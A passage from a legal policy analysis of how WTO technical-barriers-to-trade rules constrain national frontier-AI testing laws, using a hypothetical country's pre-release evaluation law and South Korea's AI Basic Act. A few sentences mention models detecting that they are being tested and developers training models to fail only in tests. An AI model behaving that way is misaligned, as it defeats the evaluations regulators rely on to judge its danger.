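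|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Formally, yes | Probably | Hardly | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8, if published as proposed | Formally, yes | Probably | Partly | Yes, unless the text gives the choice to developers |
| European Code of Practice | No | Doubtful | Yes | Yes, with no duty to start from the Code |
| Frontier Model Forum reports | No | Doubtful | Yes | Yes, with no duty to start from the reports |

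A state could argue that ISO/IEC 42001 falls outside the agreement's definition of a standard. The definition covers documents about products and "related processes and production methods", while ISO/IEC 42001 is about how an organisation manages itself. A complainant would answer that good management is part of how a company makes a safe product. The tobacco ruling probably doesn't help the state much. Organisations can leave out some controls, but ISO wrote the document for repeated use by organisations everywhere, and auditors certify companies against it.

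The state has a much stronger argument about effectiveness. When the European Commission rejected the standard for the AI Act, it objected that the standard defines risk in relation to the organisation's own objectives. A government challenging that decision would have to prove that a standard with this definition can protect the public's health, safety and rights. The EU could also show that it had used the relevant parts, since JTC 21 kept the parts that fitted. That still might not count as using the standard "as a basis", because a regulator must take account of every relevant part.

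**ISO/IEC 42119-8**, Singapore's proposed standard for testing generative AI, would be more directly relevant. Locks notes that Article 5.4 contains a similar duty to use international standards for conformity assessment procedures, so a state might have to consider the standard when it designs a test as well as when it writes a rule. After *EC – Sardines*, the lighter approval procedure for technical specifications probably wouldn't stop it from counting as an international standard.

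The document's completion isn't imminent, so a state that legislates now needn't wait for it. Once it is published, the state would have to compare its law with the parts that cover the same tests. A state that tests whether a model with tools can break into a simulated network could argue that a document limited to text systems doesn't address that risk or wouldn't detect it.

If the final text does not specify the number of prompts, a national minimum adds to it without contradicting it. If a clause instead entitled developers to choose the number, a state that set a minimum would have to argue that the standard was too weak for its purposes. Under the tobacco panel's reasoning, a very vague document might not be a standard at all. But a procedure that many laboratories can repeat is closer to an ordinary standard than to advice on carrying out a treaty, even if each laboratory chooses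 its own prompts.

The public could comment on the European Code, but national standards bodies from other countries had no right to join the chairs or to vote. Without open membership, the Code almost certainly isn't an international standard. If Brazil copied the Code's rules on testing for cyberattacks, it wouldn't get the presumption in Article 2.5. The EU also couldn't complain that Brazil had breached Article 2.4 by ignoring the Code.

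The word "appropriate" appears often in the Code, so two developers can follow the Code and run very different tests. The tobacco guidelines raise the same difficulty.

The Frontier Model Forum's members are companies, and a national standards body can't join and vote on its reports. The reports may contain the best available advice on testing models, but under the tuna ruling they don't bind a state or give it any presumption. If SC 42 adopted the same text, states would have to consider the companies' method, which they are now free to ignore.

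Article 2.4 does not currently require states to use the documents that are most useful on frontier risks. It may require them to use others, but those contain little that would help a frontier regulator. International standards therefore leave a state a lot of freedom if it acts now. The state will have less if SC 42 publishes a detailed test for dangerous capabilities, because a complainant could then plausibly argue that the international test works.

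### Can thin participation disqualify a standard?

Any country's national standards body can join ISO, and any ISO member can join SC 42. But poorer countries take little part in drafting SC 42's standards, so a state that disliked a standard might argue that SC 42 isn't open in practice.

This argument fails on a formal reading of the tuna case. The Appellate Body said a body is open if it doesn't restrict membership. It did warn against arrangements that disadvantage some countries in practice ("de facto"), but it was referring to the provisions for joining, and a shortage of engineers or travel money isn't one of ISO's provisions. The formal reading also has a practical advantage, because if absence were enough to disqualify a standard, a government could weaken any standard it disliked by staying away and encouraging its allies to do the same.

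The same judgment supports a broader reading. The WTO report quotes the TBT Committee's demand that countries have "meaningful opportunities to contribute" at the drafting stage, and says that the legal privileges of international standards make it imperative for bodies to ensure "representative participation". The more countries take part, the more readily a panel can find that governments recognise the body's work. A tiny national body has the right to join all of SC 42's groups but little real opportunity to influence them, and it is the kind of member most likely to miss votes and be demoted for it.

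The formal reading will probably prevail if a state challenges SC 42 as a whole. The treaty's test is whether membership is open, and 75 countries participate in or observe the committee. The Appellate Body also told panels to balance wide participation against the treaty's aim of encouraging international standards. A panel that disqualified an ISO committee because too few poor countries attended its meetings would cast doubt on standards for many other products.

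An attack on a single standard is more likely to succeed, provided the state can show that something went wrong in the drafting, such as an editor ignoring comments from developing countries or a group settling the main points in private calls among a few companies. In the tuna dispute, Mexico, the country relying on the standard, had to prove that the body was open. A state defending its own AI test could likewise insist that the complainant prove SC 42 was open at every stage. The state's case would be stronger if it had objected during the drafting, which is difficult for a country that didn't take part.

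Poorer countries usually have simpler arguments for not following an international standard. In Article 12.4 of the TBT Agreement, WTO members accept that developing countries shouldn't have to use international standards, including test methods, that don't suit their development, financial and trade needs. Any country can also argue under Article 2.4 that a standard is inappropriate for its purposes. For example, Tanzania may learn very little about what a model will do in Swahili from a red-teaming standard built around English prompts.

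Disqualifying a standard might not help poorer countries much. It would free every state from the standard, including rich ones with laboratories that can design their own tests. A country without such laboratories would lose a ready-made text it could have adopted with the protection of Article 2.5. In the tuna dispute, the United States used the openness argument to escape an international standard.

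## A compulsory safety test before release, checked against trade rules

Suppose a country called Norland does not want to wait for SC 42. Its parliament forbids anyone to release a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, California's threshold, until Norland's AI safety institute has run dangerous-capability evaluations on it. The developer must give the institute a copy of the model's weights and then wait 90 days. Norland has two AI companies, but both train smaller models, so for now the law affects only foreign firms.

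Norland's lawyers would probably first argue that a model is a service. We assume here that they lose and that the TBT Agreement applies in full.

### The limit and the test

Article 2 of the agreement governs technical regulations, which here means a limit on how dangerous a model may be. Articles 5 and 6 govern conformity assessment, which covers the evaluations, the access to the weights and the wait before release. American toy law sets both a limit and a test, but Norland's law sets only a test, so a developer has to submit its model without knowing what result would keep it off the market.

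By leaving out the limit, Norland might hope to avoid Article 5 of the TBT Agreement, which applies when a state wants assurance that a product meets a technical regulation or standard. Norland has neither. But a foreign government could then complain under GATT, the WTO's main treaty on goods, and a state that relies on GATT's exceptions often has to prove that its measure is necessary. Under Article 5.1.2, the complaining country has to prove that a test is too strict, as the WTO's Appellate Body explained in *Russia – Railway Equipment* (2020). Norland could lose the benefit of that rule if Article 5 doesn't apply.

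If a panel applied Article 5 anyway, Norland would have to explain how 90 days and a copy of the weights could show compliance with a rule that doesn't exist. Article 5.2.2 also requires the institute to report its results precisely enough for the developer to fix any problem, which the developer can't do without knowing the limit. If the institute passed some models and refused others, it would in effect be applying an unpublished limit, and it would find a charge of favouritism hard to disprove.

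Norland has a good reason for omitting a limit, since nobody has agreed what score on which test makes a model dangerous. But the law could set a limit without specifying a score. Article 2.8 asks states to regulate a product's performance rather than its design wherever appropriate, so the law could describe what a model must not enable people to do and let the institute choose the tests. Norland's parliament instead adds a vaguer rule that no model may pose "an unacceptable danger to critical infrastructure", and that rule becomes the technical regulation.

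### A threshold that catches only foreigners

Article 2.1 forbids a state from treating imports less favourably than similar domestic products, or than similar products from another country. The leading case is about a 2009 United States ban on cigarettes with flavours such as clove and cherry. The United States banned them because flavoured smoke makes it easier for teenagers to start, but it exempted menthol. Most of the clove cigarettes came from Indonesia. American companies made nearly all the menthol ones, which had about a quarter of the market.

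In *US – Clove Cigarettes* (2012), the Appellate Body found that clove and menthol cigarettes competed closely enough to count as similar, and that banning clove but not menthol harmed imports. A rule can lawfully harm imports if the harm comes only from a legitimate distinction that the state draws even-handedly. The American distinction wasn't even-handed, because menthol hides the harshness of tobacco just as clove does. The United States argued that a menthol ban would fill clinics with smokers in withdrawal and create a black market. The Appellate Body replied that smokers are addicted to nicotine and could still buy ordinary cigarettes. The United States kept its ban and settled with Indonesia in 2014.

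A foreign model above Norland's threshold can easily compete with a domestic model below it, and a 90-day delay harms the foreign one. Norland can still defend a threshold that catches only foreign firms if only those firms make models that could endanger a power grid. It will struggle to do so if a Norland company's smaller model can do the same hacking tasks, because Norland would then be exempting a domestic product that poses the same risk, as the United States did with menthol cigarettes. This may well happen, because training methods improve and a company can train a small model on the answers of a large one.

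Two disputes over palm oil suggest how a panel would judge the threshold. The EU caps the amount of crop-based biofuel that counts towards its renewable energy targets, and it is phasing out fuel from crops that expand too much onto forest and other carbon-rich land. In practice that fuel is palm oil, and Malaysia and Indonesia complained. Shimizu (2026), in *EU*, a review of the two cases, reports that the panel looked for a reasonable basis for the EU's distinctions and found one for the core of the measures. The panel didn't require numbers or a strict causal link between European demand and emissions.

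The EU lost on how it ran the scheme. In the Malaysian case, the WTO panel found arbitrary discrimination because the EU was late in reviewing the data behind its classification, and because its procedure for certifying low-risk palm oil had faults. According to Climate Case Chart, WTO members adopted the report in the Indonesian case in February 2025. The European Union's *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (2026) describes a data review that the Commission finished in January 2026. Indonesia wasn't satisfied and asked for permission to retaliate. The EU objected to that request in its *EU Statements as Delivered at the Special DSB Meeting, 19 March 2026* (2026).

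Training computation is a proxy for danger, much as a crop's expansion onto carbon-rich land is a proxy for emissions. A panel would probably accept the 10^26 threshold if Norland had evidence for it and reviewed it on schedule. The institute should also run its tests on the two domestic companies' models. The tests would cost little, and if the models could not do the dangerous tasks, that result would be Norland's best defence.

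The law could still be found to protect domestic companies even if it also applied to one of them. France excluded palm-oil fuel from a tax reduction for biofuels, and the EU pointed out that the exclusion had also hurt a French producer. The panel in the Malaysian case still found that the tax protected French makers of rapeseed and soybean fuel.

### Is the limit necessary?

Under Article 2.2, a technical regulation may not restrict trade more than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective, taking account of the risks of not fulfilling it. A panel weighs how much the rule contributes to the objective, how much it restricts trade and how bad the consequences of failure would be. It then usually compares the rule with alternatives that the complaining country proposes. An alternative counts only if it restricts trade less, contributes as much to the objective and is reasonably available.

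**Contribution** is the weak point in Norland's case. An attacker abroad can use a dangerous model against Norland's power grid no matter what Norland forbids, and if the developer has published the weights, people in Norland can download them too.

The case law is fairly lenient, though. In *US – COOL*, Canada and Mexico complained in 2008 about American labels showing where cattle and pigs had been born, raised and slaughtered. The panel thought the labels informed shoppers too poorly to fulfil their objective, but in 2012 the Appellate Body rejected the idea that a rule must reach some minimum level of success. A panel has to determine how much the rule contributes to its objective and weigh that with the other factors. Shimizu adds that the palm oil panel stressed the global nature of climate change when it accepted that the EU's measures contributed to fighting it.

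Norland can't rely too heavily on that comparison. European demand for palm oil can drive land clearing, whereas Norland's purchases of AI services don't cause foreigners to attack it. Its best argument is that developers would rather fix a dangerous model for everybody than maintain a separate version for Norland. That is believable for a market the size of the EU, but much less so for a country of five million people. Article 2.2 doesn't mention a state's size, but a small state will find it harder to show that its law achieves much.

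**The gravity of the harm** helps Norland more. A long power cut can kill people, even if nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a model will help an amateur cause one. In its second ruling on the American labels, in 2015, the Appellate Body said that a panel must still weigh a risk that is difficult to measure. Norland would still need evidence that the danger is real, such as a model having broken into a realistic copy of a grid operator's network.

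Complainants have often lost on the question of **alternatives**. The countries that challenged Australia's plain cigarette packets suggested higher tobacco taxes, a minimum age of 21 for buying cigarettes, advertising campaigns and official approval of each packet. The panel found that none of these would contribute as much to Australia's goal as plain packaging. Australia was using several measures together, and doing more of one wouldn't replace another. By the same reasoning, a trading partner couldn't defeat Norland's law by suggesting that Norland defend its power stations better. In the palm oil case, Malaysia proposed six alternatives, including private certification and import quotas, and also lost on necessity.

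A better proposal would be limited release, in which the developer offers the model to vetted customers while the institute tests it. Another would be to let everyone use the model at once and give the institute power to withdraw it. Both proposals are plausible if the model runs on the developer's servers, because the developer can switch it off within hours. Withdrawal is useless for a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A panel would probably uphold Norland's limit, but it might well ask why the law treats hosted and downloadable models alike.

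### How much confidence is enough?

The test is easier to challenge than the limit. Under Article 5.1.2, the test must not be stricter than necessary to give the importing state "adequate confidence" that products meet the rule, taking account of the risks if they don't. The Appellate Body interpreted these words in *Russia – Railway Equipment*.

After fighting began in Ukraine in 2014, Russia's railway certifier said it was too dangerous to send inspectors there. It issued 14 instructions suspending the certificates that Ukrainian producers needed to export to Russia. Ukraine argued that Russia could have inspected the products in other ways. The Appellate Body said to weigh whether the procedure provides adequate confidence, how strict it is, and what might happen if a faulty product got through. It also said that what counts as adequate depends on the case. Faulty railway equipment can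 derail a train, so it justifies closer inspection than most household goods.

In *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제*, 고 (2026), a South Korean trade official writing in a personal capacity, draws a similar contrast between medical devices and toys. 고 adds that an on-site inspection may be an unnecessary obstacle if a supplier's own declaration would give the same confidence. Norland can reply that frontier developers have a strong commercial interest in releasing quickly, and that a missed danger could be catastrophic. Norland therefore has a good case for testing models rigorously and doing the testing itself.

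The fixed 90-day wait is much harder to defend. A complainant would point to the 20 working days that the European Code of Practice suggests for most evaluations. If the institute finishes on day 40, the remaining 50 days add no confidence. Article 5.2.1 also requires a state to finish its tests as quickly as possible and not to put foreign products behind domestic ones in the queue. Norland could show that some evaluations take longer than the Code suggests, but that justifies a longer limit for those evaluations, not a compulsory wait for every model.

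### Who has to prove that another test would do?

Ukraine's most promising suggestion was off-site inspection. Russian rules already allowed it for products whose last inspection had found no faults and whose customers hadn't complained. The panel rejected the idea because Ukraine hadn't proved that every suspended product met both conditions. The Appellate Body found that this burden of proof was too high. Because an alternative is hypothetical, the complaining country only has to show that it is more than a theoretical possibility. The defending state must then explain why it wouldn't work, for example because of prohibitive costs or serious technical difficulties.

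The Appellate Body didn't have enough facts to decide whether the suspensions were too strict. Readers can therefore learn a good deal from the case about who must prove what, but little about how strict a state's measures can be.

A government complaining about Norland's law could suggest that the institute's staff test each model in a secure room at the developer's offices. This option is clearly more than theoretical, so Norland would have to explain why it needs its own copy of the weights. It would be a weaker argument that Norland should first have negotiated a voluntary testing agreement with each company. When Ukraine similarly suggested that Russia talk to the producers, the panel doubted that talks with an uncertain outcome count as an alternative.

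The railway case also limits how far Norland can treat countries differently. Article 5.1.1 gives foreign suppliers access to testing on terms no worse than those of other suppliers "in a comparable situation". The panel found that Ukrainian suppliers weren't in a comparable situation, largely because of general unrest and anti-Russian feeling in Ukraine. The Appellate Body said the panel should have looked at the particular suppliers and where their factories were. If Norland refused to test Chinese models for fear of spies or sabotage, it would need evidence about the developer or the site, and general distrust of China wouldn't be enough.

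### Weights and trade secrets

The institute has good technical reasons to want the weights. With them it can remove a model's safeguards, retrain the model for hacking, and examine its internal workings for signs that it detects when it is being tested. A tester who can only send questions to the model over the internet can't do any of this without the developer's help.

Article 5.2.3 lets a state require only the information it needs to assess conformity and set its fees. Under Article 5.2.4, the state must keep that information as confidential as it would for a domestic product and protect legitimate commercial interests. 고 thinks that the EU AI Act may conflict with these duties, because it can give certifiers access to the parameters of a high-risk system. Companies find AI algorithms hard to patent, so they rely on secrecy. 고 also doubts that a regulator would learn much from the parameters,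 since even a model's designers often can't explain its answers.

That doubt is reasonable if the regulator wants to know why a system rejected a job applicant. It is less convincing for a dangerous-capability evaluation, because a tester can retrain a model and watch what it does without understanding the numbers inside.

The worry about secrecy is stronger, especially because Norland wants a copy of the weights. Anyone who stole them would have the whole product, and the institute would be storing the most capable models of several rival companies. Unless the institute is as secure as developers should be under the European Code, Norland's safety law will make a dangerous theft more likely. Norland's own security experts would raise the same objection as the complaining government.

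Norland must also use the information it collects. The American meat labels broke Article 2.1 partly because farmers and slaughterhouses had to record far more about each animal than appeared on the labels. The cheapest way to manage the records was to handle only American livestock. If Norland's institute demanded a model's weights but only tested the model by typing questions into a chat window, a panel would have good reason to think the demand excessive.

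### What happens after an update

Norland's law doesn't mention updates, so a retrained version of an approved model may count as a new model and need another 90 days. Under Article 5.2.7, the state may retest a changed product only as far as necessary to find out whether it still meets the rule. A full test after every change would almost certainly break this provision, and it would also be bad for safety because it would delay fixes for flaws that users had found. But without any retesting, a developer could get a harmless version approved and then give it new hacking skills.

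The EU AI Act tries to solve this problem for high-risk systems by requiring a new assessment only after a "substantial modification". A change doesn't count if the provider planned it and the original assessment covered it. 고 points out that this assumes providers can predict how a system that keeps learning will change, which they often can't.

Norland could require a short test after a developer retrains a model or gives it new tools, but not after minor repairs. Article 5.3 also allows reasonable spot checks, so the institute could test a hosted model unannounced after its release. A spot check also helps because the model may not recognise it as a test.

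### Accepting another country's results

To spare companies repeated tests, Article 6.1 requires states to accept foreign test results "whenever possible". This applies even if the foreign procedure differs from their own, provided they are satisfied that it gives equivalent assurance. Accreditation of the foreign laboratory counts as a sign of competence, and a state may accept results only from bodies that the exporting country has designated. Article 6.3 encourages states to negotiate mutual recognition agreements, in which each accepts the other's tests.

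Norland would keep a lot of discretion, because it has to be satisfied that the assurance is equivalent. It could reasonably refuse results from a laboratory that gave the model only a few attempts at each task, or that didn't check whether the model had detected that it was being tested. But it would struggle to justify refusing all foreign results regardless of their quality. A complainant could use the joint tests that the British and American institutes ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024 to show that governments can share this work.

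If Norland refuses a test result, its reason must concern the test, not where the product was made. Russia belonged to a customs union with Belarus and Kazakhstan and normally recognised certificates issued in those countries. It refused them for railway equipment made outside the union, such as Ukraine's, and the panel found that this discriminated by origin. If Norland trusted the British institute's tests of British models, it would need a very good reason to reject the same institute's tests of Chinese models.

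### A year's notice

A state must notify other WTO members of a draft rule or test if the draft may significantly affect their trade and either no relevant international standard exists or the draft departs from one. The state must supply copies on request, allow reasonable time for written comments, discuss the comments if asked, and take them into account. The TBT Committee recommends allowing at least 60 days for comments.

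The state must then wait a reasonable time between publishing the rule and putting it into effect, so that foreign producers can adapt. In 2001 WTO ministers said that this normally means at least six months, unless waiting that long would defeat the rule's purpose. The United States allowed three months for its ban on flavoured cigarettes, which the Appellate Body found too short. The ministers were speaking of technical regulations, but 고 thinks the same minimum probably applies to tests, because trade agreements often use it for both.

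Suppose Norland notifies its draft on 1 January, takes comments until early March and publishes the law on 1 May. The law can take effect on 1 November, and the first model to go through the 90-day procedure comes out at the end of January. By then, thirteen months after the notification, developers may have replaced the models that worried parliament.

**Urgency** lets Norland move faster. If an urgent problem of safety, health, the environment or national security arises "or threatens to arise", a state may skip any of these steps that it finds it necessary to skip, as well as the interval before entry into force, so Norland doesn't have to wait for a disaster. It must still notify the measure as soon as it adopts it, explain the urgency and accept comments. An incident like the break-in at Hugging Face would make its claim of urgency much stronger, but if experts had described the danger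 for years, Norland could be asked why it hadn't started earlier. The safest approach is to adopt an emergency rule that expires after a year and, in the meantime, notify the permanent law in the ordinary way.

Delay is also a problem after the law takes effect. The *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* treats an amendment like a new measure unless the change is insignificant. An institute that replaced its hacking tasks every few months, as it should, might have to notify each new set and wait again. It also can't publish the tasks without spoiling them, because developers could train their models on the answers.

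Norland could instead notify only the testing procedure, which changes slowly, and keep the tasks secret until it stops using them. Article 10.8 helps because it lets a state withhold information when the state considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. 고 objects that if states notify only general criteria for AI, other governments can't predict how a product will fare or judge whether the test makes technical sense. The objection is fair, and publishing old tasks would only partly address it.

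### Does national security settle the matter?

Norland would still have to defend its law if it argued that power grids are a matter of national security and that trade judges should stay out of it. Article 2.2 lists national security first among legitimate objectives, but the listing only means that Norland is pursuing an acceptable goal. Norland must still show even-handedness, and a complainant can still argue that the law restricts trade more than necessary.

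The security exception in GATT Article XXI lets a state take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests in certain situations, including war or another "emergency in international relations". The first WTO panel report to discuss the exception came in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), a dispute over Russia's limits on Ukrainian goods crossing its territory, according to the case note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*. The panel held that it could check for itself whether an emergency existed. It found that one did, because of the conflict between the two countries, gave Russia wide freedom to choose its response, and ruled in Russia's favor.

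The United States insists that only the state invoking the security exception can judge whether it applies. In December 2022, WTO panels rejected its use of the exception to defend steel tariffs and a rule that goods from Hong Kong be labelled "China". The United States appealed both rulings to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeals, so neither ruling has taken effect.

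It is also unclear whether the exception applies to the TBT Agreement. Under Article XXI, nothing in "this Agreement", which means GATT, prevents a state from protecting its security. The TBT Agreement has similar language only in its preamble, which judges can use to interpret the agreement but which doesn't create an exception. However, the TBT Agreement exists to further GATT's aims, and it would be odd if it forbade a security measure that GATT allows. WTO judges haven't settled the point.

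Even if the exception applies, Norland would have to describe the ordinary release of a chatbot in peacetime as an emergency in international relations. A panel might accept this during a wave of attacks by a hostile state, but not in normal times. Claiming the exception broadly would also give other countries an excuse to block Norland's exports. Norland should therefore rely on Article 2.2 and keep the exception for a crisis.

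### A law with less legal risk

Norland could keep the main idea of its law, a government test before release, and change most of the details.

| First version | Redesigned version | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| No "unacceptable danger to critical infrastructure" | A model must not enable a person without specialist training to shut down part of a power grid | 2.2, 2.8, 5.1.2 |
| Covers only models above 10^26 operations | Also covers smaller models that do well on a short screening test, with a yearly review of the threshold | 2.1 |
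| Developer hands over a copy of the weights | Institute retrains and tests the model inside a secure facility run by the developer | 5.1.2, 5.2.3, 5.2.4 |
| Fixed wait of 90 days | Institute must decide within 45 days, with one extension if it gives reasons | 5.1.2, 5.2.1 |
| Only Norland's own tests count | Institute accepts results from foreign bodies that meet published criteria, and may add tests of its own | 6.1 |

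**The stated limit** gives the institute less freedom. If the limit covered only power grids, testers couldn't refuse a model that could contaminate a city's water supply. Parliament would have to list several dangers and revise the list, and each serious revision could require another notification. Developers would also know exactly what their models had to fail at, and could train them to fail only in tests. But voters would know how much danger their parliament had accepted, which they can't learn from California's law or the European Code.

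Models must also be able to meet the limit. AI models don't always give the same answer twice, so no test can prove that a model will never help an attacker. China raised a similar objection to the draft AI Act in 2022, when it asked the EU to drop or clarify a requirement that training data be free of errors. Norland should say how reliably a model must be able to do something before the model counts as enabling it.

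**Secure access** probably improves safety overall, because the institute would not hold a copy of the weights that thieves could steal. But the developer's staff might see the institute's tasks, or give the institute a slightly different model from the one they release. A digital fingerprint of the weights can show whether the two versions match. Keeping the tasks secret on somebody else's computers is harder, and the institute would need the right to install its own equipment. If a developer refused adequate access, Norland would have a much better argument for demanding a copy.

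**The deadline** does little harm if the institute has enough staff. If it is short-staffed and three developers submit models in the same week, the testers will drop the slow, difficult tests that are most likely to reveal a hidden ability. The law must also specify what happens when time runs out. Automatic release would reward a developer for answering questions slowly, so the law should pause the deadline whenever the institute is waiting for the developer. Automatic refusal would bring back the indefinite delay that the deadline was meant to prevent.

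Accepting foreign test results is the most dangerous concession. If Norland and ten other countries all rely on one institute's work, any mistake it makes affects all of them, and nobody runs the second test that might have caught it. The institute's government may also want its national champion to pass. Norland can limit the danger by running a few secret tests of its own on every model. A small country might still benefit overall, because its testers could concentrate on local concerns, such as the software its power grid uses, and leave the rest to larger institutes.

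Screening smaller models costs money but does not reduce safety. It closes a gap in the first version, which would have let a dangerous domestic model go untested because its makers had trained it cheaply.

Norland could also let vetted customers use a hosted model while the institute tests it. That would address the complainant's best alternative, but a careless or dishonest customer could do harm before the institute finishes testing. For a model that can attack a power grid, the risk isn't worth taking until the institute has at least run its hacking tests.

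### Rules for products that hold still

고 doesn't think careful drafting can solve the whole problem. The TBT Agreement is about thirty years old, and its drafters had in mind physical goods that a laboratory could test once, before sale, against a fixed specification. AI systems change after release, behave unpredictably and are hard even for their designers to explain. In 고's view, the friction between the AI Act and trade law comes mostly from these outdated assumptions, not from faults in the Act. 고 calls for a "paradigm shift" in the rules but doesn't propose a new text.

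The diagnosis fits some provisions better than others. "Adequate confidence" is a flexible test that can allow for a model whose behavior changes from day to day. The paper also accepts that the agreement leaves some room for the AI Act's procedures. The duty to notify every significant change fits AI much worse, because a good hacking test has to change faster than the notification procedure allows.

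A treaty amendment would take years to negotiate. The TBT Committee could deal with this problem sooner by agreeing that a state which has notified its testing procedure may replace the test tasks without a new notification. Such a decision could carry legal weight, as the committee's six principles for international standards now do. But the committee works by consensus, so China, the EU and the United States would all have to agree to let each other change their AI tests without notice.

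## South Korea's AI Basic Act: trade pressure outside the WTO

South Korea has had a law on powerful AI models, the AI Basic Act, since 22 January 2026. It requires much less than the imaginary Norland's law, because developers can release a model without a government test. American companies objected anyway. They can also ask the US government to press Korea directly, and a tariff threat works much faster than a WTO dispute.

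The National Assembly passed the Act in December 2024. ITIF, an American think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology, says in *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* that Korea was the first country to put AI strategy, industrial policy and regulation into a single statute. Little of the Act deals with safety. Of the 43 articles listed by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), only Article 32 places duties on companies because their AI systems are large.

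### What Article 32 requires

The Act's enforcement decree sets the threshold at 10^26 computing operations used in training, the same as California's. A company that operates a system meeting the threshold must identify, assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its life, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The law firm Cooley says the company may also have to take measures to protect users. The model doesn't need the ministry's approval, and neither the Act nor the decree sets a level of hacking ability that should stop a release. The developer makes that decision, as in California and under the European Code.

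A separate set of duties covers "high-impact" AI, such as systems used in healthcare, energy or hiring. A company must explain such a system's results, keep records and let people supervise it. A frontier model used to screen job applicants could fall under both sets of duties.

The fines are tiny for a frontier developer. Cooley puts the maximum at 30 million won, about $21,000, for failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a Korean representative, refusing an inspection or disobeying a corrective order. Neglecting Article 32 is not on that list, so a developer that did so would apparently be fined only if it then disobeyed a corrective order. The ministry's power to suspend a service that threatens safety is a much greater risk for a company with millions of Korean users.

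Fines are also mostly on hold. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, describes a grace period of at least a year in which the ministry generally won't investigate or fine anyone, except in cases of serious social harm such as deaths or human rights violations. Ordinary penalties can therefore start in January 2027 at the earliest, and nobody yet knows how strictly the ministry will read a developer's risk report.

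One duty applies only to foreign AI companies. Those without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if they had revenue of at least a trillion won (about $660 million) in the previous year, AI revenue of at least ten billion won, or an average of at least a million daily Korean users. The representative answers the ministry's questions and handles safety reports. ITIF wants Korea to drop these triggers and supervise any company, Korean or foreign, only if its system is high-impact. But the requirement mostly puts foreign companies in the same position as Korean ones, which already have somebody in the country whom the ministry can contact.

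Companies seem more worried about other parts of the Act than about Article 32. 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*, reports that the ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries by late September. Of these, 212 concerned transparency rules such as the duty to label AI-generated content, and 117 asked whether a system was high-impact. The remaining 132 covered the rest of the Act, including any about Article 32. A small share would be expected if the article affects only a few very large companies.

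### The dispute over the compute threshold

Article 32's exact coverage is unclear because few developers publish how much computation they used, and accounts of the rule differ. Cooley, working from the ministry's notice of the draft decree, describes computation as the only criterion. The International Trade Administration says the system must also use state-of-the-art technology and have the potential to affect fundamental rights broadly. If a system has to meet all three criteria, some models above 10^26 operations may not be covered.

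The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, commented on the draft decree in late 2025. It conceded that the duties were "not onerous" and matched what companies already did voluntarily, but it wanted the ministry to abandon the threshold. It argued that computation was becoming a worse measure of what a model can do as developers learned to train models more efficiently. It cited DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that it considered as capable as models above the threshold.

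Training DeepSeek-V3 took roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of Korea's threshold. This figure comes from a common estimate that multiplies the parameters a model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) by the number of training tokens, and then by six. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and its training data contained 14.8 trillion tokens.

CCIA also argued that the threshold would mainly affect American companies while sparing Korean and Chinese competitors, which could conflict with Korea's promises at the WTO and in KORUS, its 2012 free trade agreement with the United States. As in Norland's case, the claim would be strongest if a Korean model below the threshold could do the same dangerous things as an American one above it. But CCIA's own concession weakens the claim, because duties that only write down what American companies already do can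 hardly put those companies at much of a disadvantage.

ITIF argues more broadly that the amount of computing power that goes into an AI system doesn't reliably predict its risk, and it asks the National Assembly to remove this measure from Article 32. It wants regulators to look at how systems perform in the world instead. Korea's AI Safety Institute would test systems after release in high-impact sectors, monitor failures and publish its findings.

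The best reply is that a compute threshold only has to identify which companies should answer questions, not measure how dangerous their models are. Before training begins, a developer knows roughly how much computation it will use, and a regulator can check the figure against records of chips and electricity. With a capability threshold, someone must first decide which of the many thousands of models to test, and then test them. Including a harmless model by mistake matters little when the duties are light. ITIF's tests would be a useful addition, but they would come too late for a model whose weights thousands of people had already downloaded.

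This reply doesn't address efficient models that fall below the threshold. If a system must meet all three criteria, Korea's two extra ones don't help either, because they can only exclude models. Norland's short screening test for smaller models would fix more of the problem and also weaken the complaint about discrimination.

CCIA had some narrower requests in case the ministry kept the threshold. It asked the ministry to apply the threshold to models instead of systems, so that a developer with five products built on one model wouldn't have to assess the same risks five times. That seems reasonable. It also asked for an exemption for every fine-tuned version of a large model, which would be a mistake because retraining can give an assessed model new hacking skills. The ministry could instead let the developer reuse its first assessment and add only what the retraining had changed.

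ITIF advises that industry should lead the work on technical standards under Article 14, and that the government should only bring companies together. Under that plan, the companies that Article 32 regulates would also write most of the tests for complying with it.

### Did anyone object at the WTO?

Korea could argue that it didn't have to notify the TBT Committee of the decree. Like SB 53, Article 32 requires a company to manage and report its risks but doesn't specify what characteristics the model must have, so it probably isn't a technical regulation.

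Neither the International Trade Administration's guide nor the Congressional Research Service's September 2026 briefing, *U.S.-South Korea Bilateral Trade Relations*, mentions a WTO notification of the Act or an objection raised there. Neither set out to list such things, so this is only weak evidence that the WTO played no part. But American companies didn't need the WTO to be heard. The ministry published the draft decree in September 2025, about four months before the Act took effect, and CCIA could send the ministry about eight pages of proposed changes directly.

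### What Washington complained about in March 2026

The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) sends Congress a report on foreign trade barriers every spring. USTR (2026) announced the latest one on 31 March. Ten of its 534 pages cover Korea, three more than the year before. Two articles in The Asia Business Daily describe those pages in some detail, but neither article mentions the AI Basic Act.

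One of the complaints is easy to confuse with a complaint about the Act because it involves AI and a decision by the same ministry. The Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* reports that USTR added a section on buying AI infrastructure. In May 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT accepted bids for advanced chips and cloud services only from Korean companies. The complaint is about who may sell computing power to the Korean state, not how a developer assesses the risks of its model.

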